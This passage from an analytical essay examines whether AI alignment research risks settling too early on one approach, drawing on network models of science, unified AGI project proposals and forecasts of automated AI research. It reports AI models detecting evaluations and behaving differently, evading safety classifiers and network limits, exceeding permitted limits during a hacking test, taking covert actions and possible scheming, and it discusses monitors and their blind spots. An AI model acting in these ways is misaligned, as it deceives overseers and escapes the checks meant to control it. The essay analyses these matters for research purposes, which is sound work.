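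As a proxy for communication, they also measured how often papers that cited the same earlier work cited each other. This happened 22 per cent less often if the earlier work had used AI. The narrower range of topics therefore went together with fewer links between researchers, whereas one would expect more links if dense communication were causing the narrowing. The pattern looks more like a hub, with many papers citing one popular paper but not each other. Some of these papers were so similar that researchers may have duplicated work without knowing it. However, researchers may have read papers they did not cite, and people who read the same popular paper may think alike without communicating directly.

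A field can narrow without its individual papers becoming less original. A hundred papers might each combine ideas in a new way yet all study the same data-rich problem. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, although this depended on how researchers used AI.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whole disciplines instead of separating papers by their use of AI. They compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured topic diversity as the average difference between pairs of papers. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences after 2022, when large language models became widely available, but most of this fall came from standard passages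 about licences, data and authors' contributions. The trend became much flatter when the researchers removed 105 common phrases of this kind.

This makes a large, general narrowing since 2022 unlikely, but the method could miss a smaller one. Two papers picked at random from a discipline have almost nothing in common, so the average would barely change if a few specialised groups all turned to the same problem. The study does not measure communication or influence, or identify which authors used AI.

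Computer science was the exception. Its papers grew steadily more alike from 2015 onwards, well before large language models arrived, and the trend may have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to the field's increasing focus, first on deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and later on generative AI. Deep learning has been very successful, and a field that finds a better method should put more of its effort into it. Diversity would therefore have declined whether computer scientists had agreed at the right time or too soon.

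## Whether alignment research fits the models

Computer scientists may have been right to concentrate on deep learning, because it kept succeeding at tasks they could measure. But alignment researchers lack a trusted measure of how an approach will perform on systems much more capable than today's. How much the Zollman effect threatens them depends on how closely their work resembles a bandit problem. The bandit model assumes a fixed list of rival options, one of which is best. Each trial gives noisy but unbiased evidence about only the option tested, and researchers test only the option they currently prefer. They learn from one another's independent results, and a failed trial never prevents the next one.

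### Rivals, layers and unfinished ideas

Developers often use several safety methods together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes training it to follow a written set of values and monitoring its use inside the company. To reduce the risk from chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also uses programs to screen the model's use in real time, controls access, and rewards people who find ways around the safeguards.

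When methods can be layered, a weaker one can still be worth having. Suppose one safeguard catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and another catches 80 per cent. Researchers in a bandit model would drop the second. But if the two safeguards fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, against 10 per cent for the first alone. If the second catches only what the first already catches, it adds nothing. A developer therefore needs to know how much their failures overlap, as well as which safeguard is better.

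Approaches that work together still compete for researchers and computing power, and several may rest on the same assumption. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, much of OpenAI's monitoring assumes that models must reason in writing to do hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, relies less on written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the ability to monitor this reasoning "has no good substitute now". A substitute could eventually run alongside the existing monitoring, but researchers would have to develop it first.

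It is hard to measure how researchers and money are spread across approaches, because developers rarely break down their alignment budgets by approach and any count depends on where one draws the boundaries. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 train models on human judgements, 30 train them on AI judgements, 20 study models' internal activity and 10 work on theory. This spread is equivalent to 3.3 equally popular approaches. If training on human and AI judgements counts as one approach, because people and AI judges might overlook the same faults, the figure falls to 1.9. The lower figure is the better guide to the risk of lock-in, since a single discovery about those judgements could discredit the work of 70 people.

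The list of approaches also keeps changing. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series that summarises new research, describes the natural language autoencoder, a recent Anthropic invention. One program turns a model's internal activity into a written explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that explanation. Training the pair to reconstruct the activity accurately also makes the explanations more informative.

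Researchers invent new methods like this one and improve old ones, so alignment is more like a rugged search landscape than a bandit problem. The main danger is then abandoning an unfinished approach for a mature one, as Fatima might have done with her wheat, rather than being misled by bad luck.

Louis and Dubova distinguish problems in which finding the best solution matters most from those in which avoiding the worst ones matters more. They suggest that copying apparent success suits problems of the second kind, because in their simulations it removed the worst theories but held back the best. Protecting today's AI products is arguably a matter of avoiding the worst solutions, since one poorly protected model can do harm however safe the others are. Aligning far more capable systems is closer to a search for the best solution, because one adequate method might be enough if every developer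 adopted it.

### Who tests an approach that looks worse?

In Zollman's model, a community gets no more evidence about the uncertain option once everybody stops using it. Alignment research differs because work on one approach can produce evidence about another. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model sometimes answered in Russian unprompted. Researchers traced this to badly formed training data using natural language autoencoders, a tool for studying a model's internal activity. Such tools could also show a community that it had settled on a poor training method.

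Some organisations also specialise in finding faults in other people's AI models, such as Apollo Research, which tests for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. Approaches already in use therefore receive more scrutiny than the familiar option in Zollman's model, whose trials give researchers no new information. Abandoned approaches benefit less, because outside evaluators can test only AI models that somebody has built.

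Neglecting the alternatives may also protect the current approach from criticism. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued, as Hallgren and colleagues explain, that an accepted theory's failures often become visible only when scientists compare it with an incompatible rival. If he was right, alignment researchers who stop developing the alternatives will find it harder to see what is wrong with the approach they kept.

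### How noisy is the evidence?

The Zollman effect is largest when rival options are close in quality and data are scarce. Serious misbehaviour is rare enough in current models to create these conditions. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 internally, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that a test of 1,000 responses would include no example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new training method has halved the rate, researchers would need about 470,000 responses from models trained with each method.

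Unlike doctors waiting for patients, however, AI developers can often run that many tests. They can therefore follow the advice of Zollman's critics to collect more data rather than cut links between researchers.

Training a model involves luck that further tests of the same model cannot remove. Even with the small model in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project, repeated runs of the same set-up gave noticeably different results. A developer that trains two frontier models with a new approach has only two trials of that approach, however precisely it measures each model. If faulty data makes one model turn out badly, the developer may blame the approach. Experiments on small models are much easier to repeat, but research on the largest models resembles, in this respect, the hard, small-sample problems in which sparse networks help most.

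### Models that recognise tests

More data will not correct an error that affects every test in the same direction. Such an error can arise if models can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently when tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether an exchange seemed to serve a real need. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random record of an evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

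These scores measure what models can do when asked, and a model may never consider the question on its own. The records of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's traffic. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found the same ability in several Chinese models.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measure of internal activity could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations in each of six openly available models, although the measure may have partly responded to differences in format. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which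 answers would contain one.

Anthropic's autoencoders detected awareness above 5 per cent in Opus 4.6 on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned it. The method also registers about 4 per cent on ordinary conversations, so some of these signals may have been weak. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5, has significant awareness that it does not always put into words.

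Evaluation awareness biases a test only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence is mixed. In 2025, researchers including staff from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about being tested caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. The researchers also saw models mention tests more often after training meant only to improve their capabilities.

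Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing statements of awareness in the reasoning of openly available models had at most a small effect on their answers. In another, researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested, which shifted safety-relevant behaviour in different directions in different models. Li and colleagues note that a model may even behave worse in a test if it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no real consequences. So the bias could make an approach look either better or worse than it is.

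OpenAI's tests of Astra show how hard it can be to interpret a good result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed the limits it had been given when it faced a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its limits 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

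But according to Transformer, Astra also mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's main alignment test, which offered models a hidden shortcut. Astra never tried to take the shortcut, but in about half the cases it reasoned about how the test would be graded. Either better alignment or better recognition of tests could produce these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment at all because the model mentioned tests so often.

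### Bad luck and shared bias

The updating formula in Zollman's model shows why a shared bias is harder to correct than bad luck. Each success with B adds ln((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e)) to the logarithm of researchers' odds in its favour, and each failure subtracts the same amount. If tests record a success with frequency q, the expected change per trial is:

(2q − 1) × ln((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))

The logarithm is positive, so the direction of the change depends only on whether q is above or below one half. When B is better and the test is accurate, q is 0.5 + e and opinion drifts towards B. If a flaw in the test pushes q below one half, opinion drifts towards A even though B is better.

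In the table, e is 0.1 and B's true success rate is 60 per cent, but most of the tests understate it. The last column gives the chance that a researcher eventually gives up on B if she works alone, starts with a credence of 0.9 and reconsiders after every trial. She gives up once failures outnumber successes by six, which happens with probability ((1 − q) / q)^6 when q is above one half.

| Recorded success rate of B | Change in log odds per trial | Credence after 100 typical trials, starting at 0.5 | Chance of giving up on B, starting at 0.9 |
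|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate) | +0.081 | 0.9997 | 9% |
| 0.55 | +0.041 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 0.51 | +0.008 | 0.69 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.45 | −0.041 | 0.02 | 100% |

If B's recorded success rate is 0.51, ten such researchers working separately would all give up on B only 9 per cent of the time, because their luck is independent. A mild bias can therefore make sparse links more useful, by making a clearly better option look only slightly better. If the recorded rate is 0.45, all ten are certain to give up on B.

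No pattern of links can prevent this at 0.45. A researcher who kept testing B would see failures outnumber successes by a growing margin, in her own results and in everyone else's, until she preferred A. Researchers in a cycle would take longer to abandon B than those in a complete network, but they would still abandon it. Ordering someone to keep testing B with the same flawed test would not help either, because she would only produce more misleading results.

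Evaluation awareness can also make a worse approach look better. Suppose models trained with approach B behave safely in only 40 per cent of difficult cases, while those trained with A are known to do so in 50 per cent. If the B models recognise a quarter of the tests and always behave safely in those, their recorded success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55 per cent. Researchers would then drift towards B. In Zollman's model, people who wrongly favour B discover their mistake from their own results, but here their results would reinforce it. Adopting an unsafe approach this way is at least as dangerous for alignment as abandoning a good one.

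If models recognise tests equally often under both approaches, the better approach still scores higher, but the difference shrinks. Suppose two approaches produce safe behaviour in 90 and 80 per cent of cases, and models recognise nine tests in ten and always behave safely in those. The recorded rates would be 99 and 98 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each approach, instead of about 200, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

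### From today's systems to more capable ones

A failed trial in the bandit model does little harm, and researchers can always run another. Developers have so far been able to learn from failures such as the attack on Hugging Face, but a far more capable system might do damage that nobody could repair. Researchers therefore have to choose an approach for such systems partly on evidence from weaker ones.

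Tests on current models can mislead researchers even if every test is accurate. One approach might work in 95 per cent of cases on current models but only 60 per cent on much more capable ones, while another might work in 85 per cent now and 80 per cent later. The tests would lead researchers to prefer the first approach, whatever the structure of their network, and more trials would make them more confident in the wrong choice.

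Several findings suggest that test results may become less reliable as systems improve. Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In Louis and Dubova's simulations, the gap between how good theories looked and how good they were widened sharply as the simulated world became more complex. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, it made no measurable difference.

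None of this shows that the ranking of approaches will change as systems become more capable. Developers can check their predictions each time they build a stronger model, and if capabilities grow in small steps, an approach may show signs of failure while the problems can still be fixed. This safeguard is weaker if capabilities jump or if models learn to hide those signs.

### Different kinds of test

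A community has a better chance of correcting a shared bias if its members use tests with different weaknesses. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but one test records only 45 per cent while another records the true rate. If researchers see all the results, their opinions will drift towards B as long as more than a third of the trials use the accurate test, even if they don't know which test is flawed. Researchers who see only results from the flawed test would still drift towards A, so in this case more communication can keep the community from rejecting B. Hallgren and colleagues' simulated gas observers likewise needed to hear from others who measured mass.

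Simply pooling the results can give flawed tests too much weight, because they may be easier to run. If an automated benchmark supplies 99 results for every one from a slower and more accurate investigation, the pooled result will depend almost entirely on the benchmark. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a separate conclusion from each kind of test and then comparing them. If the tests' flaws are independent, the tests are unlikely to all mislead researchers at once, and any disagreement between them would be a reason to investigate further.

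Anthropic assessed Opus 5 using several kinds of evidence, including automated audits, monitoring of internal use, analysis of the model's internal activity and external testing by AISI. But it ran most of the evaluations itself. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the assessment of an earlier model, points out that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that this does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

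Tests that only observe a model's behaviour may all share the problem of evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls it "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". AISI has tried to reduce the problem with a tool that simulates realistic use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to models' internal workings. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave during the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity.

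These methods also have weaknesses. An internal measure may respond to the format of a question instead of the model's awareness that it is being tested, and adjusting a model's internal activity may change more than the researchers intend. Monitoring real use avoids artificial test conditions but usually detects a failure only after it happens, which is acceptable only if the damage can be repaired.

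## What a single AI project would change

Separate developers, each testing their own models in their own way, have some protection against a bias that affects every test. A unified AI project could lose that protection or strengthen it, depending on what it unified. Merging the developers could change how much researchers communicate, who chooses the approach, who divides the money and computing power, which AI models and tools researchers use, and whether anyone outside can continue with an approach the project has rejected. These changes need not happen together, and not all of them make premature convergence more likely.

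### Proposals for one project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a view on whether the government should start one. She recommends giving each alignment approach its own team, because nobody knows which approach will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results, and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising.

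Separate teams that eventually merge would be a form of transient diversity. The risk is that they merge too early. An approach can look promising after a lucky run or on a flawed test, and if the teams merged at that point, they would stop testing the alternatives. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a formal channel for dissent, but it is meant for technical staff to raise safety risks, not to keep unpopular research going.

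Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an international version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded to run a global satellite network. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Hiring several could preserve different approaches, but if it hired only one, that company's managers and the project's board would choose the approach.

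Other designs would unify AI development less. One would limit the central project to safety testing and pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and let more than five companies adapt the resulting models and sell access to them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition that would develop several AGIs in a coordinated way.

### Is one project a good idea?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one American-led project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They find it very unclear which would be better. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but it might provoke China to move faster. It would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it might attract more serious attacks.

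Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have no western rival, could keep its best systems for itself, and would work closely with the government. They think this would make a coup easier and leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that people who put it higher may conclude otherwise.

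Research diversity plays almost no part in the essay's argument. The essay lists "reduced innovation" among the reasons a single project might be slower, and an appendix mentions that competition can encourage innovation. Its main critics don't rely on diversity either. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are misaligned systems, and even one of those could be catastrophic, so the critic argues that the world should make as few draws as possible. One of the essay's authors replies that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible project with a solution might rescue the rest.

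Both arguments depend on how different the projects' approaches are. If five projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one will is 23 per cent. If each has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent. But if all five use the same approach, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chances are 5 and 40 per cent, the same as for a single project.

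The comments also include a possible historical example of lock-in. Fusion researchers once studied many small reactors of different designs. According to one commenter, supporters of building a very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, then won most of the government money for about half a century, so better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another commenter thinks fusion became centralised because it was hard, and credits its recent revival to better materials and electronics. A third notes that many of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. None of the commenters shows that an abandoned design would have worked better. If the first commenter is right, central funding caused the lock-in, rather than too much communication.

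### More communication, or less?

Developers publish only some of their alignment research. The critic who made the urn argument complained that they had mostly shared work with no direct application to products, such as studies of models' internal activity, because methods that improve a product are valuable to competitors. Outsiders also know little about how much of their own research developers have automated with AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says this knowledge depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

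Outside evaluators provide another link. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic has since said it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators could find a flaw in one developer's methods, but they do not put all the developers in touch with each other.

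Information can travel much faster inside a company than between companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month. If the two figures cover roughly the same agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. A finding on a shared forum could influence thousands of agents within minutes, long before another company read about it in a paper. OpenAI also says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

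The figures do not show how often Anthropic's agents read each other's results, and many of the agents may be doing unrelated engineering work. But no agent could follow 29,999 others individually. A group that large would need summaries, leaderboards or common instructions, and whatever everyone read would act as a hub. Anthropic monitors its agents' actions and blocks about one decision in 47,000. That monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so it might not flag an agent for adopting a mistaken research conclusion.

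Merging the developers would extend this fast communication to all frontier AI researchers. In Zollman's model, this makes premature agreement more likely when the problem is hard, but usually not by much. The merger could help if different developers' tests have different flaws, because researchers could compare results that companies now keep private.

A state-run project might instead restrict communication. Forethought's international proposal calls for very strong security, and an AGI project might not adopt the original Intelsat's policy of sharing all its technical information. In the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reply suggests that members could share only some kinds of information. For example, each founding member could hold an encrypted piece of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers could still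 share results while the weights were protected. But if the project also forbade its teams to discuss their work with each other, they could form a sparser network than open science does, even though they all worked for one organisation.

### One leadership

Keeping teams apart would do little to protect a neglected approach if the same person chose what they all worked on. Suppose five developers each have a leader who sees all of her own organisation's results and assigns everyone to the option she thinks is better. As in Zollman's model, option B is better, and each leader starts with her own random credence that it is. The formula for the chance of giving up on B, (1 − c) / c, then gives these approximate results:

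| Arrangement | At least one leader settles on B | Every leader settles on B |
|---|---|---|
| One leader for everyone | 31% | 31% |
| Five leaders who share all results | 77% | 77% |
| Five leaders who share nothing | 84% | 0.3% |

Putting everyone under one leader does far more harm here than sharing results. When five leaders share everything, the most optimistic one keeps testing B after the others have given up, and they all learn from her if B does well. Without sharing, the chance that at least one leader finds the better option is slightly higher, but the others seldom find it. That would be a poor outcome if one developer with a bad approach could cause a catastrophe, as in the urn argument.

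Secrecy inside the unified project would not change the first row. If the leader sees every result and assigns all the work, it doesn't matter whether her researchers hear from one another.

Having five leaders is no advantage if they all start with the same opinion and share every result. The opinions of real AI company leaders are probably neither identical nor independent, and these leaders also fund more than one approach at a time. A single leader could do the same by always keeping one team on B, so the danger comes both from having only one leader and from how she assigns the work.

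### Money, models and outsiders

A single budget could help or hurt the search for good methods. In Nakajima's model, central direction gave the best results when it spread the searchers out and the worst when it sent them all to one box. Forethought's international proposal would use the combined budget to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This could make research on the largest models more difficult, because the money for ten runs at the current size would pay for roughly one run ten times larger, and researchers could then try only one variation of a method instead of ten.

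A single project's budget would also set the amount of safety research for the whole frontier. With several developers, one company can cut its safety research without changing the others' budgets. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted to safety work about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. The company considers these estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

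Using one set of AI models would probably reduce diversity, because agents built on the same model may favour the same alignment approach. Nearly all of He and colleagues' agents, for example, began their search at the same point. The plan for a central project that does only pre-training and safety testing would not solve this problem, even if many companies adapted the model. A common model does have one advantage for research, because two teams that get different results from it can rule out a difference between base models as the explanation.

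Losing outside groups is the change most likely to make a mistake last. If several developers all abandon a good approach, any one of them can later return to it without asking the others. Forethought's proposal would have members stop frontier training outside the project, and would offer non-members cheap access to AI and a share of the project's equity if they stopped too. Independent researchers could still work on theory and small models, but that may not be enough to show that a rejected approach works at the frontier.

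Danchev and colleagues' findings on centralised communities and Azoulay and colleagues' findings on the deaths of eminent scientists give some indirect support for letting researchers work outside the project. Neither study involved a legal ban on outside work, which would be harder to overcome than reluctance to challenge a famous scientist.

Such a monopoly would be weaker if a leading project had to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model, a measure Hadshar and Davidson mention. They suggest it to stop the leader from gaining too much power over its rivals, but it would also let outsiders test neglected approaches on fairly advanced models.

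### The case for unification

The most persuasive argument for a single project is that competing companies may pursue less varied research than their number suggests. They have similar products, customers and deadlines, so they may all choose methods that improve the next model and neglect the same long-term problems. A single project could assign people to those problems, and it would have less reason to prefer an approach just because it could ship soonest.

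A single project could also learn more from failures. Suppose a training method has a fault that shows up in one run out of five, and five developers each try the method twice. Each developer has a 64 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If they combine all ten runs, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 11 per cent. The developers could exchange this information without merging, but they may not want to tell competitors about a failure or give away a valuable method.

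A warning might also be easier to act on in a single project. As one commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's essay points out, the project's researchers could stop to investigate early signs of scheming before building a more capable system. Competing developers would all have to agree to stop, or a regulator would have to make them.

These benefits depend on what the project's leaders want. Hadshar and Davidson observe that teams inside one organisation can still race each other, and that a government that centralised AI to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down. A leader under that pressure could have the same reasons as a company to move everyone onto the method that would be ready first, and would have the authority to do so across all frontier AI research.

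## Speed against accuracy when time is short

A leader who moves everyone onto the method that will be ready first may choose badly, but a community can also lose by taking too long. Across Zollman's six-member networks, reliability varied by only about ten percentage points, while the average time to agree on the better option, excluding failed runs, ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. He observed that a small gain in reliability sometimes took much more time. Sparse networks also took longer to give up the uncertain option when it was worse.

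Zollman also found that complete networks agreed faster as they grew, while cycles and wheels became slower. The draft of *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock and colleagues, reports results for networks of 100 researchers at Zollman's original settings. The complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average to agree. The cycle succeeded in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

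An undecided researcher needs to see about 1,150 batches to be nearly certain of B. In a complete network of 100 where everyone tests B, she would see that many in about 12 rounds. On a cycle she sees at most three batches a round, so she needs about 380 rounds, however many people there are. The cycle as a whole takes much longer, because B's supporters have to win over their neighbours one after another around the circle.

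### Agreeing before a deadline

If a round lasts a week, the complete network of 100 takes 20 weeks on average and the cycle about 38 years. If a round lasts a day, they take 20 days and about 5.4 years. A community that must decide within a year would do better with the complete network in both cases, even though the cycle is more reliable in the end. The best network is the one with the highest chance of reaching the correct conclusion before the deadline:

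chance of being right in time = chance of agreeing by the deadline × chance that the agreement is correct

If the complete network is sure to agree in time, the cycle of 100 is the better choice only if its own chance of agreeing in time is above 99.12 per cent. In a group of ten, where the success rates are about 89 per cent for the complete network and 97 per cent for the cycle, the threshold is about 92 per cent.

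These figures are only a rough guide. The times are averages, so some cycles will finish early and some complete networks will finish late, and a proper calculation would use the whole spread of times. The simulations also require a credence of 0.9999, whereas an organisation that accepted 0.95 would need only about a third as much evidence.

A cycle is also an extreme case. If each of the 100 researchers shared results with the 20 people nearest to her on the ring, she would see up to 21 batches a round and could be nearly certain after about 55 rounds instead of 380. *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning* (2021) describes simulations of such rings in a different model, where evidence reaches the agents at a set rate. Adding neighbours sped up agreement, but when evidence was plentiful, having more than 20 did not speed it up further. At some levels of noise, the less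 connected groups were also more accurate. A community with a deadline may therefore be able to drop many of its links without taking much longer to agree.

How long a group takes to decide may matter more than how its members are linked. *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy* (2019) simulated noisy group decisions in 200-member networks with different arrangements of links. Slower decisions were more accurate, but among decisions that took the same time, the arrangement made little difference to accuracy. The simulations did not test the effect of density, because every network had the same number of links.

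The model's rounds also have no fixed length in real time. A round might take an afternoon for an automated benchmark or several months for training a frontier model. If each round took three months, even the complete network of 100 would take five years.

### When might AI automate AI research?

The deadline that matters most for alignment researchers is when someone must choose an approach for a system whose failures nobody could repair. Forecasters more often estimate when AI will take over AI research, because progress could then speed up sharply.

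Several forecasters changed their estimates after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

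Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose to use alone rather than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of this in 2027 was somewhat below 50 per cent, but that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it appeared by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

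In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that influential AI forecasts rely on benchmarks, whose problems are neater than those in real work. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would suggest that it could handle tasks more than thirty times as long at that success rate. If he is right, automated research could be years further away than the fast forecasts imply.

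The fast forecasters have also changed their minds often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the same three wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, they inferred an acceleration from METR's report, though even the fastest version of their model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. Lifland then moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

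The table shows how many rounds would fit between the start of 2027 and different dates. The last date is hypothetical, for a reader who finds Naam persuasive.

| AI automates AI research at the end of | Weekly rounds | Daily rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 52 | 365 |
| 2028 | 104 | 731 |
| 2030 | 209 | 1,461 |
| 2036 | 522 | 3,653 |

The complete network takes 20 rounds, which fit into every cell of the table, while the cycle takes 1,977, which fit only into the last cell, with daily rounds until 2036. A forecast that leaves little time therefore favours wide sharing, while one that leaves more time allows a moderately sparse network. If each round takes three months, only four fit before the end of 2027, and researchers would probably have to choose an approach before any network had produced a reliable agreement.

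Uncertainty about the date also counts against very slow networks. Someone who gives a 40 per cent chance to the end of 2027 and a 60 per cent chance to 2036 should give the cycle at most about a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time, far below the 99.12 per cent it needs. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that plans in general should work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

The deadline for choosing an alignment approach could come before or after research is automated. It could come before if developers hand alignment research to AI systems whose work they cannot check, or after if the first automated researchers are still weak enough for people to correct.

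### Would faster research leave time for diversity?

AI agents could make the rounds shorter. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have exaggerated, but we would also expect such a gap if AI speeds up only part of the work.

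Suppose a week-long round consists of four days of researchers' work and three days of training and testing. If the researchers' work becomes 12 times faster, the round still takes more than three days, and the cycle of 100 needs 18 years instead of 38. Even if that work took no time, the cycle would need 16 years. To finish in one year, it would need rounds of about four and a half hours.

It is unclear whether training and testing will set the pace like this. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion. It was also studying how capabilities progress on well-specified tasks, and some alignment tests could be slower, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use.

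The bottleneck also determines how much diversity slows research. If researchers' time is scarce, AI agents can work on approaches that nobody would otherwise have time to develop. But if computing power is scarce, five approaches that share it equally each get a fifth, and each may take five times as long to test.

Faster agents can also bring the deadline closer, because they work on capabilities as well as alignment. Suppose the deadline is 52 weeks away and alignment researchers complete one round a week. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, the deadline arrives in 26 weeks and the researchers still complete only 52 rounds. Automation gives them more rounds only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each faster generation of models leaves less time to check that a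 new model is safe before it helps to build the next.

### Acting without agreement

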